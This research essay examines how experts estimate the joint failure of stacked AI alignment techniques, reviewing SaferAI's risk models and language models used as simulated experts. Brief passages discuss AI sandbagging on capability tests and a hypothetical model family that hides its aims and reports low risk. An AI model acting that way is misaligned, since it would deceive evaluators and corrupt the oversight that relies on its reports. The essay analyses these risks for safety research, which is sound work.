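A stack of alignment techniques resembles Carlsmith's chain, because multiplying the conditional failure probabilities gives the probability that every technique fails. Yudkowsky's point about later stages is especially relevant here. In the earlier example of seven techniques that share an unknown failure rate, the probabilities that each technique fails, given that all the previous ones have, are 0.2, 0.33, 0.43, 0.5, 0.56, 0.6 and 0.64. The joint failure probability is about 0.003. An expert who gets the first two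 right but gives 0.4 for each of the rest, reluctant to go higher, would estimate about 0.0007, less than a quarter of the correct value.

If an expert's direct estimate of joint failure differs from the chain's product, the organisers can review each stage with them and ask whether they accounted for the earlier failures.

### How the exercises compare

| Exercise | Conditional questions | Joint questions | Test questions | Weighting |
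|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Yes, assuming very capable AI will exist | No | None, though some forecasts can now be checked | Equal; means and medians |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Not for the main extinction figures | No | 38 resolved by mid-2025 | Equal; a median for each group |
| Conditional trees | Yes, on near-term signs | No, but the answers imply joint probabilities | Near-term signs, not used to score experts | No performance weights |
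| LEAP, wave 9 | Yes, on AI progress | No | Some forecasts will be checkable within a few years | Equal; a median for each group |
| Delphi study, 2026 | Yes, on general efforts to reduce risk | No | None | Equal; means |
| Carlsmith's estimate | Yes, each premise on the earlier ones | Yes, by multiplication | None | One author, with separate reviews |
| AIRO | Yes, on the capability of the best AI system | No | None used for weighting | Equal; median of four models |

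None of these questions is about a specific alignment technique. The experts judged AI as a whole, a kind of harm, or the general difficulty of alignment, and an analyst can't infer from their answers the probability that RLHF and debate fail together. An expert could give a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe while believing that techniques nearly always fail together, if they think dangerous systems are unlikely, or that techniques fail largely independently, if they think such systems are almost certain.

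The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) lists a 2025 working paper on a narrower subject, biological risks from language models and how well safeguards would reduce them. That paper concerns misuse by people, but a panel on alignment could similarly ask for the risk with no technique in place, with technique A alone, with technique B alone, and with both. Asking about A and B only as a package would repeat the difficulty with the Delphi study's pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical particular mitigations are, and questions about pairs of techniques would fit well there.

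## How quantitative AI risk models treat dependence

Most surveys and forecasting panels ask for the probability of a catastrophe as a whole. People who build quantitative risk models divide the catastrophe into parts, ask experts about each part and calculate the total, so they have to decide how the parts depend on one another. The most fully documented models come from the research organisation SaferAI. Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI describe risk modelling as mapping the causal paths from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each path is. SaferAI has applied this approach mainly to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

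### From an expert's range to a simulation

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates risk from how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm if it does. For each input, experts give the two limits, best guess and level of confidence described earlier. The analysts then fit a Beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1, to each expert's answer about a probability. For amounts such as damage in dollars, they use a related distribution called PERT, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

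The analysts treat the best guess as the mode, the most likely value, because research suggests that people tend to report the mode. The earlier expert gave technique A a range of 0.05 to 0.5, a best guess of 0.2 and 80 per cent confidence. A Beta distribution that peaks at 0.2 and has 80 per cent of its weight in that range has a mean of about 0.31. If the expert gives the same answer for B and the failures are independent, the joint failure probability is about 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 from multiplying the best guesses. Organisers should therefore tell experts whether "best guess" means the most likely value or the average.

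A computer then runs the model many times, each time drawing one value for every input and calculating the result. The spread of results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, but not how much the harm would vary from year to year.

### Why each run uses a single expert

In each run, the program also picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions, because an expert's errors tend to be correlated. Someone who is too pessimistic about one input is often too pessimistic about the others for the same reason.

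SaferAI's procedure chooses one expert per run, which gives an average joint probability of 0.0625. If the program chose between Maya and Jonas separately for each technique, half the runs would combine Maya's figure for one technique with Jonas's figure for the other. The average would then be 0.04, the same as averaging their figures for each technique before multiplying. Choosing one expert per run therefore avoids the loss of dependence that comes from averaging inputs first.

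This approach captures only the dependence that comes from disagreement between experts. Within a run, the program draws each of Jonas's inputs separately, which treats his doubts about technique A as unrelated to his doubts about technique B. If both doubts reflect a single uncertainty about how hard alignment is, the program would have to draw one failure rate and use it for both techniques.

### Shared parents and missing links

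SaferAI's models can represent a shared cause because they are Bayesian networks, in which analysts can add a variable that influences several others, such as an attacker's skill. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the main shared cause is the AI system's capability, measured by the hardest task it can solve in a set of tests. Experts estimate the other inputs separately for each level of capability, so the model reflects that a more capable AI tends to make several steps easier at once. An alignment panel could do the same by estimating how often A and B fail at several levels of capability. If the panel were unsure which level a future system would reach, the failures would become dependent, as they did when alignment could turn out to be easy or hard.

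The method paper mentions copulas as a way to model dependence without a known cause, but leaves them out for simplicity. Replying to critics in a 2026 forum discussion, SaferAI researcher Krys called the independence of the inputs a limiting assumption. He said copulas would give already burdened experts more parameters to estimate, and that bad estimates might do more harm than good. The models also set the term for unlisted causes to zero.

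In a misuse model, some of the errors from ignoring positive dependence can offset one another. Ignoring it makes an attack look less likely to succeed when the attacker must complete several steps, and more likely when the attacker has alternative routes. A stack of alignment techniques fails only if every technique fails, so ignoring positive dependence always makes the stack look safer than it is.

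A shortcut in the companion study would cause more trouble for alignment techniques. Its experts estimate the probability of each step given only that the previous step succeeded. This is exact if each step requires completing all the earlier ones, because success at the previous step then implies success at those before it. Alignment techniques don't meet this condition, since technique B can fail while technique A holds. In the earlier example of seven techniques with a shared unknown failure rate, the joint failure probability was about 0.003. An analyst who conditioned each failure only on the one before it would multiply 0.2 by six factors of one third and get about 0.0003, roughly one eleventh of the correct value.

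The companion study describes its network as "somewhat underparameterized". The network gives the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but an analyst can't use it to work out the probability of one step given another. A developer deciding which technique to add to A would need this kind of conditional probability.

The method paper also identifies a common cause that could outweigh every other input. Test scores may understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers did not bring out its full ability or because the system deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Every estimate based on those scores would then be too low.

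Expert review is unlikely to reveal a missing link of this kind, because a wrong number is easier to spot than a missing connection between two numbers that both look reasonable. SaferAI tested its review process by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, in one case changing 90 per cent to 25 per cent, and rewriting the reasons to match. The reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and tested only wrong numbers.

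### The argument for fewer parameters

Asking experts about the dependence between every pair of factors would have added much more work to an already heavy task. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to the companion study, and nine accepted. They worked on one of its nine models, which had ten factors. They estimated each factor at five levels of capability, so each expert gave 50 sets of estimates and reasons in the first round and again in the second. The process took weeks or months. Ten factors form 45 pairs, so one question about each pair at each level would have added 225 questions to every round.

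*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models "simply assume parameter independence" and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one part of a harmful task is probably good at the other parts too. But the number of pairs of parameters that might be dependent grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The paper concludes that the effort of modelling dependence well is a strong practical reason to use fewer parameters. It adds that the parameters describing dependence may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose of modelling it.

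This is good advice for a model with dozens of inputs, but it is less convincing for joint failure. Leaving out the correlation between A and B sets it to 0. If experts can say only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the joint failure probability is between 0.056 and 0.12. That range is wide, but all of it is above the 0.04 that independence gives, so even a poor estimate of the correlation is better than none.

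The analyst also doesn't need to ask about every pair. With ten techniques, asking for every marginal and pairwise failure probability takes 55 questions. If one shared cause accounts for the dependence, 21 are enough: one for the probability of the cause, and two for each technique's failure probability with and without it. Merging techniques such as RLHF and RLAIF would also save questions, but the expert would then have to work out mentally how often the two fail together, and nobody could check that estimate.

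The workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of a risk but rank the same intervention as the most effective at reducing it, and the paper suggests that this agreement may matter more for decisions than accuracy. However, dependence can change the ranking. In the earlier choice between adding B and adding C, an analyst who assumed independence would calculate joint failure probabilities of 0.04 with B and 0.02 with C, and recommend C. But C fails only when A does, so the correct figure for C is 0.1 and B is the better choice, even though every model that assumes independence would rank C first.

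The paper also reviews an approach by Jackson and colleagues, which may suit alignment better because it includes safeguards as variables in the network. It is meant to show when a cyber threat crosses a threshold that should trigger a response, such as pausing deployment.

### Splitting the question or asking for the outcome

Researchers also disagree about whether to split the question into narrower ones at all, and SaferAI's method paper gives arguments on both sides. A narrow question is easier to answer because the expert has fewer things to weigh at once. Splitting also shows which mechanisms drive the risk, where a safeguard would help most, and which uncertainties are worth reducing. But an expert may have a good sense of how often something succeeds without being able to list every way it can happen, and a model built from such a list will miss some. Experts may also picture different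 mechanisms when they answer narrow questions, so the combined answers may not describe any coherent scenario.

As a compromise, SaferAI splits a risk into parts until an expert can estimate each one, but stops when further splitting would add more error than it removes. This typically happens when data exist for the whole but not for the parts. SaferAI's analysts also avoid steps whose outcomes would send an attack down different paths, because such steps create dependencies. An alignment analyst can't avoid dependence this way, because dependence is what the analyst wants to measure.

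In the 2026 forum discussion, a critic argued that experts would do better if asked directly about the damage they expect, because they could then allow for things the model leaves out, such as defenders investing more after heavy losses or attacks multiplying once they become profitable. The critic also distrusted the easy agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a structure chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

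Krys agreed that the models miss such feedback but doubted that direct questions would capture it better. He said that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently, and that with a broad question they might imagine quite different scenarios without anyone noticing. SaferAI's side also cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting improved people's estimates, but conceded that these are old and may not apply to AI. SaferAI would like to try both approaches and use the direct answers to check the model, but has so far lacked the time and money.

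The critic's point about agreement is especially strong for joint failure. Two experts could each give both A and B a 0.2 chance of failing, while one thinks they fail together in 4 cases out of 100 and the other in 16. An organiser who asked only about single techniques would see perfect agreement. Yet direct questions about joint probabilities produced the least accurate answers in the experiments by Clemen and colleagues, so they are a poor replacement for questions about the component probabilities. It makes more sense to ask for both and have each expert explain any gap between them.

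*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses the direct approach. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several specified abilities. The 1.5 per cent already reflects any beliefs the experts had about how these abilities reinforce one another, but an analyst can't recover those beliefs from it.

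Researchers on the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project began with the earlier problem of what the questions mean. They built a diagram of the disputed claims behind arguments about AI catastrophe, with links showing how each claim affects the others. They thought averaging experts' probabilities would be of little use while the experts still disagreed about the terms, so they designed an exercise in which an expert sorts cards bearing AI safety terms into piles and explains the grouping. When they described the exercise, they had tried it only among themselves.

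The same exercise could reduce the number of questions about dependence. Experts could sort Dung and Mai's seven techniques into piles they expect to fail together. If they made one pile of three and two piles of two, the organisers could ask about the five pairs within piles and the three relationships between piles, instead of all 21 pairs.

The project also planned to include what it called meta-uncertainties, such as doubts about long-term forecasting, the elicitation and the model's structure. These doubts affect every estimate at once, so they act as shared causes of error.

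### Language models as simulated experts

Because qualified people are scarce, SaferAI has also tried replacing them with a language model. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. On the scenario that the nine human experts had judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because of these differences, the humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

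The simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the humans did. They also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one would, which is incoherent because the more capable AI in the question could do everything the weaker one could.

The method paper summarises four tests of the approach by Quarks and colleagues (2025). The simulated experts could tell from descriptions which computer security tasks had taken people longest. Their estimates of risk generally rose with an AI's capability, and moved in the right direction when the organisers changed the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences. The simulated experts also closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups. All four tests concern single quantities, so an estimator could pass them while treating all the quantities as independent.

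Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a larger evaluation in *Scalable Delphi*, using three sets of cybersecurity tests on which researchers had already measured how often various AI agents succeed. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two older models, the correlation between the estimates and the true results was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the average of the other agents.

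The panels relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation on two of the three sets fell below zero. Knowing how familiar AI systems compare would be much less useful for judging a future system. The simulated experts' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true result in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

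Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Agreement was worse for distant or open-ended quantities. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

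In the repeat of SaferAI's study, Lorenz and Fritz asked simulated experts about the size of a ransom payment when a victim pays. The briefing gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. Four of the five experts in each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who don't pay. This is much like giving a joint probability when asked for a conditional one. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the written reasoning, restated the condition explicitly and got sensible answers. Correcting a human panel in the same way would have meant calling everyone back.

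Varying the simulated experts' backgrounds added little diversity. In the first round, answers from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while answers from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the characters read a summary of one another's answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. An analyst should therefore treat agreement among five characters played by one model as close to a single expert's opinion, not five separate ones.

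Lorenz and Fritz aimed to estimate individual quantities for a risk model, so they did not test judgements of dependence either. Researchers could easily adapt their design to do so by giving a simulated panel counts of how often several pairs of safeguards fail together, then asking it to estimate a withheld count for another pair. They could also compare answers given in one long conversation with answers given in separate ones. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a shared conversation makes related estimates more coherent but lets earlier answers influence later ones.

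### When AI systems estimate the risk from AI

A simulated expert belongs to the same class of technology as the system it judges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this epistemic circularity and warns that it may get worse as AI systems become more capable and better at recognising evaluations. A system might then give biased estimates, possibly for strategic reasons.

The danger is greatest when the cause of joint failure also corrupts the estimate. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a family of models hides its aims. If it does, a model from that family will always report that the risk is low. If it doesn't, the model will honestly report a low risk 90 per cent of the time. A low-risk report therefore slightly raises the chance that the family hides its aims, from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.22.

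Circularity can also arise without deception. A language model's training data probably includes the same papers the human experts have read, including their published estimates, so the model's agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right. Using models from several developers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and the forecasting errors of leading models are highly correlated.

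Human experts are scarce and expensive, so the workshop paper doesn't reject simulated ones, but it calls for more validation and for combining them with human judgement. For joint failure, simulated experts seem most useful for finding ambiguous questions, checking coherence and suggesting shared causes for people to consider. Organisers should report the simulated experts' probabilities separately from the human panel's.

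### Misuse data and loss of control

SaferAI's analysts could use cyberattacks carried out without AI as a baseline. Criminals attacked computers long before language models existed, so there are incident reports, case studies and some figures on how often attacks succeed. The experts then judged how much AI would change those figures. The method paper acknowledges that loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, has no such baseline. For example, there are no data from before RLHF on how often superhuman systems deceive their developers.

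Misuse data have serious problems. According to the workshop paper, sources disagree widely about the damage from the same kinds of incident, and vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI was involved. Analysts can still compare a misuse model with real events and revise it, but loss of control has no historical cases for comparison and no agreed list of steps like the one cybersecurity analysts use. The method paper says its approach should extend to loss of control, but SaferAI said in the forum discussion that it was taking a very different and more qualitative approach there.

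An alignment panel could still adopt much of the method. It could elicit ranges with written reasons, run the calculation separately for each expert, and give the techniques named parent nodes for shared causes of failure, such as deception or a capability jump. It would have to drop the assumption that each failure depends only on the previous one, add a term for unlisted causes, and find a substitute for the historical baseline.

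The workshop paper's proposal for partial validation is a modest substitute when nobody can test a whole risk model. Researchers can run controlled experiments on parts of the model and compare the results with the experts' estimates. For alignment, once the panel has recorded its predictions, researchers could train small models with technique A alone, with B alone and with both. If the experts predicted that B would fail in 25 per cent of the cases where A does, and it failed in 60 per cent, they would have good reason to revise their estimates for stronger systems. An accurate prediction would be less informative, because a small model may be unable to deceive its developers in the ways that could defeat both techniques at once.
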